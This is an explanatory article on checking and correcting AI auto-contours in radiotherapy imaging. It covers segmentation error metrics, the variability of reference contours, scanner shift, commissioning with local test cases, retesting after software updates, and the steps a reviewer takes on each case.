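# Correcting AI Segmentation Errors in Clinical Imaging, and Whether Automatic Prompting Reduces the Work of Checking

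## What a segmentation is and how its errors are measured

Medical image segmentation means marking which pixels of a scan, or which voxels (the small boxes that make up a three-dimensional scan), belong to a given structure, such as a kidney or a tumour. The outline of the marked region is its contour. Clinicians have long drawn contours by hand, one slice at a time. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that an expert may need four hours or more for a single head and neck cancer case. Software can now draw a first version in under a minute, which a clinician then checks, corrects where necessary and signs off.

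The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) notes that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved nine suppliers of auto-contouring software in September 2023, provided that a healthcare professional reviews the contours before clinical use. The amount of work this review takes and the number of errors it misses depend first on what counts as an error and how large the error is.

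Most of the measured evidence comes from radiotherapy. A treatment planner needs contours of the target volume, which is the tissue to treat, and of the organs at risk, which are nearby healthy tissue whose dose must stay below a limit. Planning software shapes the radiation beams around these contours, so a misplaced contour can misdirect the dose. Cardiologists outline the heart's ventricles at their fullest and emptiest, then use the two volumes to calculate the share of blood pumped out with each beat. Neurologists and oncologists want the volume of a lesion, such as the core of a stroke or a tumour that may be growing. In a volume measurement, opposite errors at two edges can cancel out, but a radiotherapy plan built on the same contour would be wrong at both edges.

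### How a model produces a contour

Older atlas-based software takes contours from a library of 20 or more previously outlined patients and warps them to fit the new scan. Deep learning systems use a neural network that learns patterns from scans people have labelled. During training, the network labels each scan, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its labels and the human ones. Nikolov and colleagues trained their network on 663 CT scans from University College London Hospitals.

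Their network, a 3D U-Net, first reduces the scan in steps to coarser grids, which combines information from a wide area, and then restores the original resolution. For every voxel it outputs 21 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each organ, and a cut-off turns each number into a yes or a no. The "yes" voxels for an organ form its mask, and the border of the mask is the contour on the clinician's screen. The 21 answers are independent because a voxel can belong to both the spinal cord and the spinal canal. The range of organ sizes caused some difficulty, since the cochlea fills about 65 mm³ and the brain about 1,400,000 mm³. Nikolov and colleagues counted only the 5% of voxels with the largest errors for each organ, so that easy background voxels would not dominate the training.

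This procedure has no separate step that checks the result against anatomy, and it produces an output for any scan, even one quite unlike the training scans. Auto-contours often have smooth edges and a plausible shape, which the Royal College of Radiologists warns can make some errors hard to detect.

### Missing tissue and excess tissue

If $A$ is the set of voxels in the auto-contour and $R$ is the set in the reference contour, then missing tissue is everything in $R$ but not in $A$, and excess tissue is everything in $A$ but not in $R$.

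Leaving tissue out of a contour and including too much cause different harms. If the contour of an organ at risk leaves tissue out, the planning software does not protect the omitted part, and the patient may suffer more side effects. If it includes too much, the planner may reduce the dose to the tumour to spare tissue that did not need sparing. For a target volume, leaving tissue out can give part of the tumour too little dose, and including too much exposes the surrounding healthy tissue to a treatment dose.

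A signed volume difference gives some idea of whether an organ was under-drawn or over-drawn. *Deep learning auto-segmentation on multi-sequence magnetic resonance images for upper abdominal organs* uses the percentage difference in volume, which is negative when the organ is under-drawn. But missing and excess tissue can cancel out. Kiser, Barman and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, avoided this problem by counting only the voxels that a reviewer had to add, which they called the false negative volume.

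### Four metrics

The **Dice coefficient** is the most common measure of overlap:

$$\text{Dice}(A,R)=\frac{2\,|A\cap R|}{|A|+|R|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the volume of $A$, and $A\cap R$ is the region that $A$ and $R$ share. The result ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical segmentations. A misplaced voxel counts the same whether it lies just outside the true border or several centimetres away, and missing and excess voxels enter the formula in the same way.

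**Surface Dice** compares borders instead of volumes. Nikolov and colleagues introduced it because a reviewer redraws a surface, and they wanted to know what fraction of it needed redrawing. Write $\partial A$ and $\partial R$ for the two surfaces, $d(x,S)$ for the distance from a point $x$ to the nearest point of a surface $S$, and $\tau$ for a tolerance in millimetres:

$$\text{Surface Dice}_\tau=\frac{|\{a\in\partial A: d(a,\partial R)\le\tau\}|+|\{r\in\partial R: d(r,\partial A)\le\tau\}|}{|\partial A|+|\partial R|}$$

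In this formula the bars stand for surface area. A value of 0.95 means that about 95% of the surface is within the tolerance $\tau$ and 5% needs correction. The score depends heavily on $\tau$, so a surface Dice reported without its tolerance is close to meaningless.

The **Hausdorff distance** describes the worst disagreement. For every point on one surface, find the nearest point on the other; do the same in the opposite direction; keep the largest distance:

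$$H(A,R)=\max\left\{\max_{a\in\partial A}d(a,\partial R),\ \max_{r\in\partial R}d(r,\partial A)\right\}$$

A single stray voxel can determine this value, so researchers often give the 95th percentile of the distances instead, which drops the largest 5%.

**Added path length** is the length of contour that a person must draw to correct the segmentation. Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation in radiotherapy*, proposed it, and it tracks recorded editing time more closely than Dice does. With $R_s$ as the corrected region on slice $s$ and $A_s$ as the original one:

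$$\text{APL}=\sum_s |\partial R_s\setminus\partial A_s|$$

Added path length is the number of pixels on the corrected outline that were not on the automatic outline. Multiplying this number by the pixel width gives an approximate length. Unlike false negative volume, added path length includes lines drawn to shrink a region as well as lines drawn to enlarge it.

The formulas seem more standardized than the software that computes them. Overlap is easy to count on a grid of voxels, but calculating distance requires deciding where between two voxels the surface lies and how to measure its area. *MeshMetrics* (2025) describes these steps as non-trivial, and *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) points to the many in-house and open-source tools in use. A small difference in Hausdorff distance between two publications may therefore come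 from differences in their code.

### A worked example

Take an organ shaped like a block, 100 mm by 100 mm across and 150 mm long. Its volume is 1,500 cm³, about that of a liver. With slices 2.5 mm thick, the organ covers 60 slices. The auto-contour matches it exactly except that it stops four slices early, 10 mm short of the lower end. The overlap is then 1,400 cm³, and

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\times 1{,}400}{1{,}400+1{,}500}=0.966.$$

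That score counts as excellent, even though the whole lower face of the organ is 10 mm out of place. If the tumour lies just below the organ, the missing slab is where the dose changes most steeply. The Royal College of Radiologists asks for millimetre accuracy in stereotactic treatment, which delivers high doses in very few sessions. To repair the error, a clinician has to draw four new outlines of 400 mm each.

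The table gives the other metrics for this error and for two variations: an auto-contour that runs 10 mm too far, and one that is correct at both ends but has a pit 20 mm square and 10 mm deep in one side.

| Error | Dice | Surface Dice at 3 mm | Hausdorff distance | 95th percentile | Added path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 10 mm short | 0.966 | 0.86 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 1,600 mm |
| Runs 10 mm too far | 0.968 | 0.87 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 0 mm |
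| Pit in one side | 0.999 | 0.99 | 10 mm | 0 mm | 160 mm |

Dice is almost the same for the contour that stops short and the one that runs too far, although the first leaves out 100 cm³ of organ and the second adds as much. The contour that runs too far has an added path length of zero because the reviewer only has to delete the surplus slices, not draw anything. The pit is the most worrying case. It affects less than 5% of the surface, so the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance excludes it, and only the full Hausdorff distance gives its depth. Even that figure is of limited help in practice. The Royal College of Radiologists considers rare, local errors in large organs unlikely to show up in any per-organ metric, because harmless differences, such as small airways included in a lung contour, also produce large maximum distances.

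The Dice score here depends largely on organ size. The same 10 mm shortfall would lower it to 0.86 in an organ only 40 mm long.

Real contours show a similar pattern. *Auto-segmentation for total marrow irradiation* reports a mean Dice above 0.9 for the stomach, oral cavity, rectum and bowel, but on average less than 70% of their surface lay within 1 mm of the comparison contour. Vaassen and colleagues show two hearts, each with a Dice of 0.94 between the automatic and corrected contours. One needed 678 cm of new contour and the other 409 cm. The heart that needed more redrawing had the smaller Hausdorff distance (0.92 cm against 1.34 cm, averaged over slices), since a long, shallow error requires more redrawing than a short, deep one but produces a smaller Hausdorff distance.

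A low score can also be harmless. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes automatic contours of the duodenum and small bowel with a Dice of 0.61. Clinicians accepted them because the software had mainly put the boundary between the two organs in a different place, and both organs had the same dose limits.

### The reference is uncertain too

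All these formulas treat $R$ as the truth, but $R$ is a contour that one expert drew or several agreed on, and other experts would have drawn it differently. The Royal College of Radiologists calls manual contours only a surrogate for ground truth. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Hu similarity coefficient*, regard the usual reference as one of several clinically acceptable contours.

How much physicians disagree depends on the structure. In prostate cancer, *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment by HyperSight-CBCT* reports a Dice between physicians of 0.96 for the bladder, 0.85 for the prostate and 0.59 for the penile bulb. Part of this difference in Dice is again due to the size of the structures. The distance between the physicians' contours varied much less, with a 95th percentile of 2.1 mm for the bladder and 3.4 mm for the penile bulb.

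Tumour targets can be harder to contour consistently. In *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk* (Baier, Koelbl and colleagues, 2026), ten senior radiation oncologists contoured the same throat cancer, and the largest planning target volume was nearly twice the smallest. Segmentation also varies in nuclear medicine, where physicists estimate the dose from an injected radioactive drug. *Innovative approaches in precision radiation oncology* describes an exercise in which 178 participants analysed the same patient data. Segmentation was a major source of the differences in their dose estimates, and measured activity varied by 7% for healthy organs and up to 24% for lesions.

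This limits what a comparison with one expert can prove. In *CT-based deep learning auto-segmentation of high-risk clinical target volume*, two physicians independently outlined a cervical cancer target, and their contours overlapped with a Dice of 0.80. The model's contours overlapped about as much with each physician's, at 0.81 and 0.80. Similar overlap doesn't establish that the model's contours were as safe, because the errors can be in different places.

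Nikolov and colleagues designed their metric to allow for disagreement between experts. For each organ, they measured how far apart oncologists' contours lay and set the tolerance $\tau$ to the 95th percentile of those distances. This is sensible, but it means that larger errors count as acceptable on organs where the experts agree less.

Disagreement may also be confined to one spot. Trimpl, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer*, asked nine clinicians to outline ten lung tumours. For one tumour, the contours varied by less than 3 mm over most of the surface but by 18 mm at the lower end. A single Dice value for the whole tumour gives very little information about a region like this.

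Observers agree more when they all start from an auto-contour. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found less variation after editing, most clearly for well-defined organs such as the lungs and bladder, with limited benefit in complex anatomy. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two reviewers who leave the same mistake uncorrected also agree with each other.

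### What checking consists of

Verification burden is the time and attention a clinician spends on an AI segmentation before signing it off. It has four components, and a tool can reduce one without changing the others.

- **Inspecting the images.** The Royal College of Radiologists advises clinicians to check each structure on every slice and in all three planes, with display settings that suit the organ. A perfect contour needs this work as much as a bad one, since the reviewer does not know beforehand which it is.
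- **Judging whether a discrepancy matters.** The reviewer compares the contour with the local protocol and asks whether the difference would change the treatment plan. If it would not, the College sees no need to edit.
- **Editing.** This is the redrawing that added path length and surface Dice try to estimate.
- **Checking the edit.** A correction that looks right on the axial slices can leave a step in the side view, or make the organ overlap its neighbour.

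Editing is the easiest component to measure, though it may not be the largest. Trimpl and colleagues used software that logged the time clinicians spent drawing and counted all other time as observation. Observation took up 67% of the total when clinicians worked by hand and 74% when they used a tool that extends a contour from one slice to the next. The tool cut drawing time by 23% but left mean observation time unchanged, so the average case went only from 22 minutes to 19. These shares do not apply directly to reviewing a finished auto-contour, because the clinicians were still producing the outline themselves. Observation also included moving through the scan and switching tools, and the log could not separate inspection from judgement.

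Time alone is an unsafe measure of burden, because a reviewer can save time by looking less. Suppose a clinician glances at the block-shaped organ above and approves it with its last 10 mm missing. Editing time is zero, the added path length between the automatic and approved contours is zero, and their Dice score is 1, so the case would count as a complete success for the software. Automation bias (favouring an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong) and anchoring bias (being drawn towards the first contour one sees) make this more likely. A study of verification burden therefore has to report missed errors, meaning clinically relevant errors still present after review, as well as the minutes saved. It has to count those errors against a reference that the same reviewer did not produce by approving the software's contour.

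## Deciding which scanners, protocols and patients the tool may be used on

An auto-contouring tool that needs little correction at one hospital may need much more at another where the images, patients or contouring rules differ. A department therefore tests the tool on its own scans before clinical use, a process radiotherapy staff call commissioning. It then records the scope of use, meaning the structures, scan types and patients for which it has tested and approved the tool.

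### How scanner settings change a contour

A segmentation network works from the brightness values stored in a scan's voxels. Training fits its weights to the brightness, texture and surroundings of organs in the training scans, and the weights normally stay fixed in clinical use. If another scanner gives the same tissue different values, the contour can move even though the anatomy is the same. This kind of difference between the training scans and the scans a tool receives is called scanner and protocol shift.

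Changes in scanner or protocol affect MRI more than CT. CT values follow a scale anchored to air and water, but MRI brightness has no fixed unit. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, notes that field strength, pulse sequence, reconstruction software and the manufacturer's choices all alter contrast and texture. Changing the sequence (the timing of the scanner's radio pulses) can reverse the contrast at an edge. For example, the fluid around the spinal cord is darker than the cord on T1-weighted images and brighter on T2-weighted ones. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, also describe CT as more consistent than MRI.

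CT images vary with the radiation dose, the reconstruction kernel and the contrast phase, which depends on the delay between injecting a contrast agent and scanning. The aorta is far brighter than the muscle beside it shortly after the injection, but looks almost the same as the muscle without contrast agent. In *The ASC Module*, a preliminary study of aorta segmentation, researchers multiplied image intensity by a fixed factor of 1.1 or 1.4, depending on the group of scans. Accuracy improved on poorly enhanced scans and, to their surprise, on well-enhanced ones too, which suggests that the network works best within a certain range of brightness.

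A lower dose gives a noisier image. The kernel is the filter that helps turn the scanner's raw measurements into a picture. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* explains that a hard kernel, suited to lung and bone, gives fine detail but more noise, while a soft kernel, suited to soft tissue, gives a smoother image. Reconstruction can also change without a new scanner. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that a software upgrade may bring in a new reconstruction algorithm without anyone considering its effect on auto-contouring.

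Researchers can test these settings separately from the patient. In *Impact of slice thickness, pixel size, and CT dose*, Huang, Rhee and colleagues (2021) turned 11 head and neck scans into 183 versions by changing the slice thickness and pixel size and adding simulated low-dose noise. The anatomy is the same in every version of a scan, so any change in the contour must come from the settings.

A patient's organs change shape and position when the patient lies prone instead of supine, wears an abdominal compression belt or has a full bladder. A metal hip creates streaks across the neighbouring tissue, and the training scans may not include its shape. Surgery may have removed an organ, but the network still produces an output. The College adds that the amount of fat between organs affects performance.

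### Four reasons for disagreement with local contours

A tool's contours may differ from those of local clinicians for reasons other than the scanner. Zhu distinguishes shifts in image acquisition from unfamiliar structures, unusual patients and genuine ambiguity, and warns against labelling them all "out-of-distribution". Those commissioning the tool also have to account for differences in contouring rules between hospitals.

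| Source of disagreement | Example | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | A new CT kernel | Errors follow the scanner or setting, across many patients | Restore the old setting, adapt the model to local scans, or exclude the protocol |
| Unfamiliar anatomy | A horseshoe kidney, or bowel after surgery | Errors occur in a few patients with ordinary scan settings | Exclude the patient group and contour by hand |
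| Different contouring protocol | Brain drawn with or without the brainstem | The same difference in nearly every patient, with good borders elsewhere | Choose a model with the local definition, or apply a fixed edit |
| Real ambiguity | A tumour edge that blends into inflamed tissue | Local experts disagree in the same place | Ask a second reader and allow for the uncertainty in the treatment margin |

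Neither identifying unusual patients nor checking the model's confidence estimates can replace a local test, because the tool may still work on an unusual patient, and the estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training data.

Differences in contouring protocol are easy to overlook because the contours can still look good. The College gives the example of the heart, which clinicians usually outline alone for oesophageal cancer but must outline with the pulmonary artery for stereotactic lung treatment. *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy* reports the same difficulty with rectal cancer models tested on ten patients from each of two other hospitals. Neither hospital drew one of the three targets. One outlined only the top and bottom layers of the tumour, and the researchers left those contours out of the comparison. Retraining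 on sharper images would not have solved either problem, because both came from how the hospitals drew their contours.

### Results from other hospitals and scanners

The same rectal cancer study also shows how an average can hide a failure. For the target it could test at both hospitals, the Dice was 0.84 at one and 0.85 at the other, and 95th-percentile Hausdorff distances were 7 mm and 8 mm. The full Hausdorff distance averaged 31 mm at one hospital but 101 mm at the other, with a standard deviation of 226 mm. Ten patients would give about that mean and standard deviation if nine had distances near 30 mm and one had a stray contour more than 70 cm away. A reviewer could delete such a contour in seconds, but only after scrolling far enough to find it.

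Two heart MRI studies give an idea of how much accuracy is lost without local training data. *PULSE* (2025) tested a model on M&Ms, a set of cine heart MRI scans from several centres and manufacturers, without retraining it. The model reached a Dice score of 0.748 and was weakest on the right ventricle. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on part of M&Ms and two similar datasets, and it averaged 0.891 across the three. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

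Foundation models are trained on broad data and meant for many structures and scan types. After adaptation, they seem to lose less accuracy at new sites than models trained from scratch, although they still lose some. Fu and colleagues trained CineMA to fill in hidden parts of 15 million unlabelled heart images from 74,916 people, and then to segment using a much smaller labelled set. Its average error in the left ventricle's ejection fraction (the share of blood pumped out per beat) was 3.3 percentage points on held-out scans from the labelled datasets. The error was 4.8 points on outside scans from a population with markedly higher ejection fractions, still lower than that of the models trained from scratch.

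Fu and colleagues also used pairs of scans of the same person, nearly all taken within a week, in which the ejection fraction should hardly change. The coefficient of variation between the two results was 8.5% for CineMA, 10.2% for the same network without the first stage of training, and 12.0% for a U-Net. For an ejection fraction of 60%, a variation of 8.5% is about 5 percentage points. CineMA's advantage may be overstated because the U-Net was an ordinary one, and researchers often find it harder to beat nnU-Net, a procedure that configures a U-Net to suit each dataset.

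Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, were more careful about this. They adapted DINOv2, a foundation model trained on 142 million natural images, and compared it with U-Nets trained using the nnU-Net recipe. The table gives their results for breast ultrasound. The surface score is the share of the border that falls within a tolerance of about 1% of the image width.

| Breast ultrasound images | Dice, adapted DINOv2 | Dice, plain U-Net | Surface score, adapted DINOv2 | Surface score, plain U-Net |
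|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training source | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Outside dataset BrEaST | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Outside dataset BUS-UCLM | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Outside the training source, Dice fell by an average of 0.17 for the U-Net and 0.09 for DINOv2, the foundation model. But less of DINOv2's surface lay within the tolerance, so its contours could need more redrawing despite the higher Dice. It also missed more lesions entirely. In one outside set of 380 colonoscopy images, it returned an empty mask for 10, while the U-Net returned no empty masks. An empty mask gives the reviewer nothing to correct and no hint of where to look. The images were two-dimensional, most results come from single training runs, and the findings may not carry over to CT or MRI.

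Other foundation models need a prompt, such as a click inside the organ or a box around it. Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, tested their model, SonoBase, on seven ultrasound datasets kept out of its training. They scored overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, which gives lower values than Dice. With a box, SonoBase averaged 79.8%, and SAM2, a general model with no ultrasound training, averaged 73.1%. SonoBase's scores with a box ranged from 63.0% for cervix scans from China to 87.9% for kidney scans from nine scanner models at one Canadian centre. With a single click, its average fell to 64.5% and its kidney score to 61.0%.

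Much of the accuracy in the kidney therefore came from the box. Qin and colleagues derived both boxes and clicks from the reference contours, and a hurried clinician would place them less exactly. Qin and colleagues also stress that SonoBase did better on the outside datasets than the rival models did on benchmark data. But SAM2's score with a box rose from 52.4% on the benchmark to 73.1% on the outside datasets, so those datasets were probably easier once a box was available.

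Foundation models can perform poorly without adaptation. *How Well Do Segmentation Foundation Models Generalize* (2026) tested them as supplied on paired structural and functional scans, including PET, and most configurations had a mean Dice score below 0.6.

Results are more favourable when the changes to the scans are simulated. Basu (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, added noise, blur and contrast changes to 1,051 CT slices from 41 scans and found that a general model, SAM, outlined the spleen about as well as before under moderate changes. But editing an existing slice does not reproduce a different contrast phase or an abdomen altered by surgery. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 19 kinds of corruption to five datasets. Brain MRI was the most stable, with a loss of only 0.019 in overlap. Of the 15 most damaging corruptions,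 9 were specific to medical imaging, so a test limited to general noise and blur would have missed them.

### Commissioning a tool

The Royal College of Radiologists asks for at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, from data not used to develop the tool. It lists this as mandatory in its table of requirements but writes "ideally" in the accompanying text. The cases should represent the department's usual patients and include some difficult ones, such as very large or very thin patients and those with metalwork, earlier surgery or no contrast agent.

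Keeping test data separate from training data is difficult. Kutlusan and Li found that all 60 images in one widely used polyp test set also appeared in another benchmark. They also removed 114 near-duplicates from a set of 647 breast images. A manufacturer may not disclose its training data, so the safest scans to test on are recent ones that never left the hospital.

For the reference, the College suggests a consensus contour or a clinical contour that at least two clinicians have independently checked. The department then compares the auto-contours with it in several ways:

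- **Geometry.** Staff calculate at least one measure each of overlap, distance and volume. There are no agreed pass marks, and local variation between clinicians gives a more useful comparison than a fixed Dice value.
- **Dose.** Planners make treatment plans from the manual, automatic and edited contours, then place each set of contours on each plan and compare the doses. This usually takes more patients than the geometric test, because tumours vary in position, shape and size.
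- **Visual review.** Clinicians rate how much editing each contour needs. The College considers looking at the images the main way of finding rare or local failures.
- **Time.** If the purpose is to save time, the department checks that reviewing and correcting takes no longer than contouring by hand.

Staff also keep a list of the errors they find. Typical errors are a spinal cord contour that stops too early, a bowel contour that leaves out gas, a brainstem contour that overlaps the cord, missing slices, and an oesophagus drawn in its normal place although a tumour has pushed it aside. Staff use the list to train reviewers, who would otherwise look mainly for the mistakes that people make.

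The results determine the scope of use. The College wants the scope to list the approved structures, imaging protocols, clinical protocols, dose schedules and patient groups, and any exclusions. For prostate treatment, it might include the bladder and rectum on non-contrast CT with 2 mm slices, for adults lying on their backs, and exclude patients with hip replacements or earlier pelvic surgery. A tool trained on CT should not contour MRI scans. Excluded patients need manual contouring, which reduces the time saved, but reviewers spend less time repairing contours that were unlikely to be usable.

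### What 20 cases can and cannot exclude

Suppose that a tool fails seriously in a fraction $p$ of patients and that the test cases are a random sample of them. The chance that all 20 cases pass is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

If the tool has no failures in 20 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one patient in seven, at the upper 95% confidence limit. A department would need 59 cases without a failure to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

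| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 20 cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

Failure rates in this range are realistic. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* compared four products on abdominal scans. Median Dice for the liver was between 0.92 and 0.95, but 8% to 12% of the contours were outliers, depending on the product. An outlier is a contour with an unusually poor score. It may not be dangerous, but if serious failures were equally common, the chance of seeing none in 20 cases would be between 7% and 19%.

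The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the test cases notices every failure. Adding difficult cases on purpose makes a weakness more likely to show, but the sample is then no longer random, and the result gives little information about any one group. If 5 of the 20 patients have metal hips and all 5 contours pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for patients with metal hips is still 45%. A department that wants to include these patients needs to test more of them, and otherwise has good reason to exclude them.

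### Repeating the test after a change

The College recommends keeping a library of test scans with known results and rerunning the tool on it at least once a year and whenever the imaging system changes. The same model can produce different contours if the hardware, supporting software or available memory changes. The College also advises archiving the tool's original output files, because other systems may remove the version number when they pass the data on. Between tests, auditing reviewers' edits can reveal problems sooner.

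Because the images in a fixed library stay the same, the library is good at detecting changes in the software, but it cannot detect the effect of a new scanner until the department adds scans from that scanner. The College advises adding cases over time.

In *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested two updates of a commercial product, Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, on 109 patients at a hospital in Tokyo. To save work, they first compared each new version with the previous one, using strict limits of 0.99 for Dice, 0.05 cm for mean distance and 0.2 cm for Hausdorff distance. They then compared only the organs outside at least one limit with the oncologists' contours, which reduced the number of organs to compare from 28 to 9.

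The clearest deterioration was in the rectum. Across 25 patients, the mean Hausdorff distance from the oncologists' contours rose from 0.76 cm to 1.13 cm after the first update (one passage of the article misprints the unit as millimetres), while mean Dice stayed at 0.85. About half of the increase came from one patient, in whom the new version drew an isolated contour away from the rectum, giving the largest distance, 5.68 cm. Without this patient, the new mean would be about 0.94 cm. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the p-value was 0.041 and this was one of 33 tests. The images are stronger evidence, as the new version drew the rectum too short in 9 of the 25 patients.

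A 20-case library would almost certainly have revealed the short rectum error. It affected 36% of patients, so the chance that none of 20 random cases would have it is about 1 in 7,500. The stray contour affected 4% of patients, so 20 random cases would miss it 44% of the time.

Tomita and colleagues report that the manufacturer did not disclose the decline in its documentation. They did not measure the effect on dose, and 15 patients had a gel spacer next to the rectum, which may itself have disturbed the contours.

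The same update appeared to improve the brain contour, with the mean Hausdorff distance falling from 2.94 cm to 1.37 cm, but only because the new version left out the brainstem, which matched the local definition. A department whose dose limits are based on a brain contour that includes the brainstem would have had to change its protocol or edit every case. The second update improved the bladder contour on average, but in one patient the new contour included the prostate. With the looser limits that researchers more commonly use, the first comparison would have shown no change in the bladder contour, and nobody would have examined it further.

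## Checking and correcting one case

After a department has approved a tool for a type of scan, its staff still have to check every patient's contours. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* (Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works for head and neck cancer at the University Medical Center Groningen. The hospital's system uses the name of the scan protocol to forward each CT scan to the contouring software, which sends a file of contours to the treatment planning system. A radiation therapist (therapeutic radiographer in the UK) then checks the contours of the organs at risk against the department's guidelines and corrects them before anyone plans the treatment.

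Different people usually contour the tumour and the organs at risk. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, notes that clinical oncologists usually draw the target volumes, while technologists, dosimetrists or radiographers may contour the organs at risk. The oncologist normally takes overall responsibility for both. Physicists checking the finished plan, or colleagues at a peer review meeting, may notice a bad contour, but the planner then has to make a new plan. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore prefers peer review to happen before planning.

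### The order of checking

The College's advice on checking a case amounts to five steps.

1. Confirm that the case is in scope. The reviewer compares the patient, the position on the couch, the type of scan and the planned treatment with the department's list. For a patient in a clinical trial, the reviewer also confirms that the trial allows auto-contours, and edits them to match the trial's definitions.
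2. Set the right image window. A CT scan records more levels of brightness than a screen can show, so the viewer displays a chosen range, called the window. Lungs need a lung window and bowel an abdominal one. If the window is too narrow, gas and fat can both turn black, and the reviewer may take gas inside the bowel for fat outside it. The window also affects how large an organ looks.
3. Begin with the structures where an error would most change the dose. These are the target volumes and the organs closest to them.
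4. Inspect every slice in three planes. The axial view shows the body in cross-section, the sagittal view from the side and the coronal view from the front.
5. Accept, edit or redraw the contour.

The third step depends on how steeply the dose falls. Suppose it drops evenly from 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) to 30 Gy over 10 mm beside the tumour. If an organ's contour is 3 mm out of place there, the dose at its edge is wrong by 9 Gy. In a region that receives a uniform 5 Gy, the same 3 mm error doesn't change the dose at the edge.

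The review comes before planning, so the reviewer has no dose map yet and has to judge by distance from the target. In *Adaptive-Driven CT Simulation-Free Soft Tissue Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy*, a report on one patient, staff displayed a 2 cm shell around the target to show where the organ contours needed most care. Organs further away still need checking because the planning software may send dose through tissue that a contour has left out.

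Once the contours are right, the reviewer adds any safety margins around organs and resolves overlaps between organs and target. If an MRI scan was aligned with the CT scan to help with contouring, the alignment may be slightly off, so the reviewer does the final check on the main planning scan. The College also suggests using a checklist for each part of the body and renaming each reviewed contour so that colleagues can tell it from the raw output.

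### Typical errors

The table follows the College's catalogue of common errors and adds how a reviewer might recognise each one.

| Error | Examples | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length | Spinal cord, oesophagus or top of the thigh bone ends too early or too late | Each axial slice looks right, but in the side or front view the contour ends at the wrong level |
| Confusion with neighbouring tissue | Bowel contour omits gas; another organ's contour takes in the windpipe | The line follows a sharp edge that is not the organ's border, or a separate patch appears on a distant organ of similar brightness |
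| Distortion by a tumour | Oesophagus beside a tumour in the chest | The contour keeps the organ's usual course and cuts through the tumour |
| Metal artefact | Hip replacement, dental work | The contour bends, bulges or breaks off where streaks cross the organ |
| Missing slices, holes, loose pieces | Processing faults in any organ | A gap appears in the side view, or a fragment lies away from the organ |
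| Small structures | Cochlea, optic nerve, optic chiasm, penile bulb | The contour covers only a few slices, and a small shift moves much of it off the organ |

An organ contour of the wrong length can greatly affect the dose. *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution* examined the bowel bag, the region within which the bowel can move, in patients with pelvic cancers. For the patients whose bowel contours staff edited, the edit took about three and a half minutes and reduced the average error in the dose to the hottest 0.5 cm³ from 14.6 Gy to 5.1 Gy.

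Even a small shift in a contour matters when the structure is small. A cochlea of 65 mm³ has the volume of a ball 5 mm across. If a contour of that ball has the right shape but lies 2 mm to one side, its Dice coefficient is only 0.43. On slices 2.5 mm thick, the cochlea appears on two or three images, so the reviewer has little to judge by. NICE found that contours that needed major edits or were unusable were typically of small structures such as the cochlea and the pituitary gland.

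Many of these errors are hard to see because the contours are smooth. Poor manual contours often have visible flaws, such as a shaky line or a step between two slices drawn separately, and experienced reviewers learn to look again at those places. Auto-contours often lack these flaws even when they are wrong, so a neat outline is no evidence that the software found the organ.

Brouwer and colleagues suggest that a network trained on contours from many people averages out their differences, which smooths the result and slightly shrinks it. The reviewer then sees a plausible contour that is a little too small, and anchoring bias may make it seem right. Hiding the contour for a moment lets the reviewer find the organ's edge in the image before comparing it with the contour.

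### Accept, edit or redraw

The decision to accept or edit a contour depends on whether the change would affect treatment. *CT-based deep learning auto-segmentation of high-risk clinical target volume* gives workable definitions of three levels of correction. A contour needs no correction if it is acceptable as it is, and a minor correction if part of the border needs editing. It needs a major correction if many slices need substantial work, it misses an important region, or the clinician has to redraw nearly all of it.

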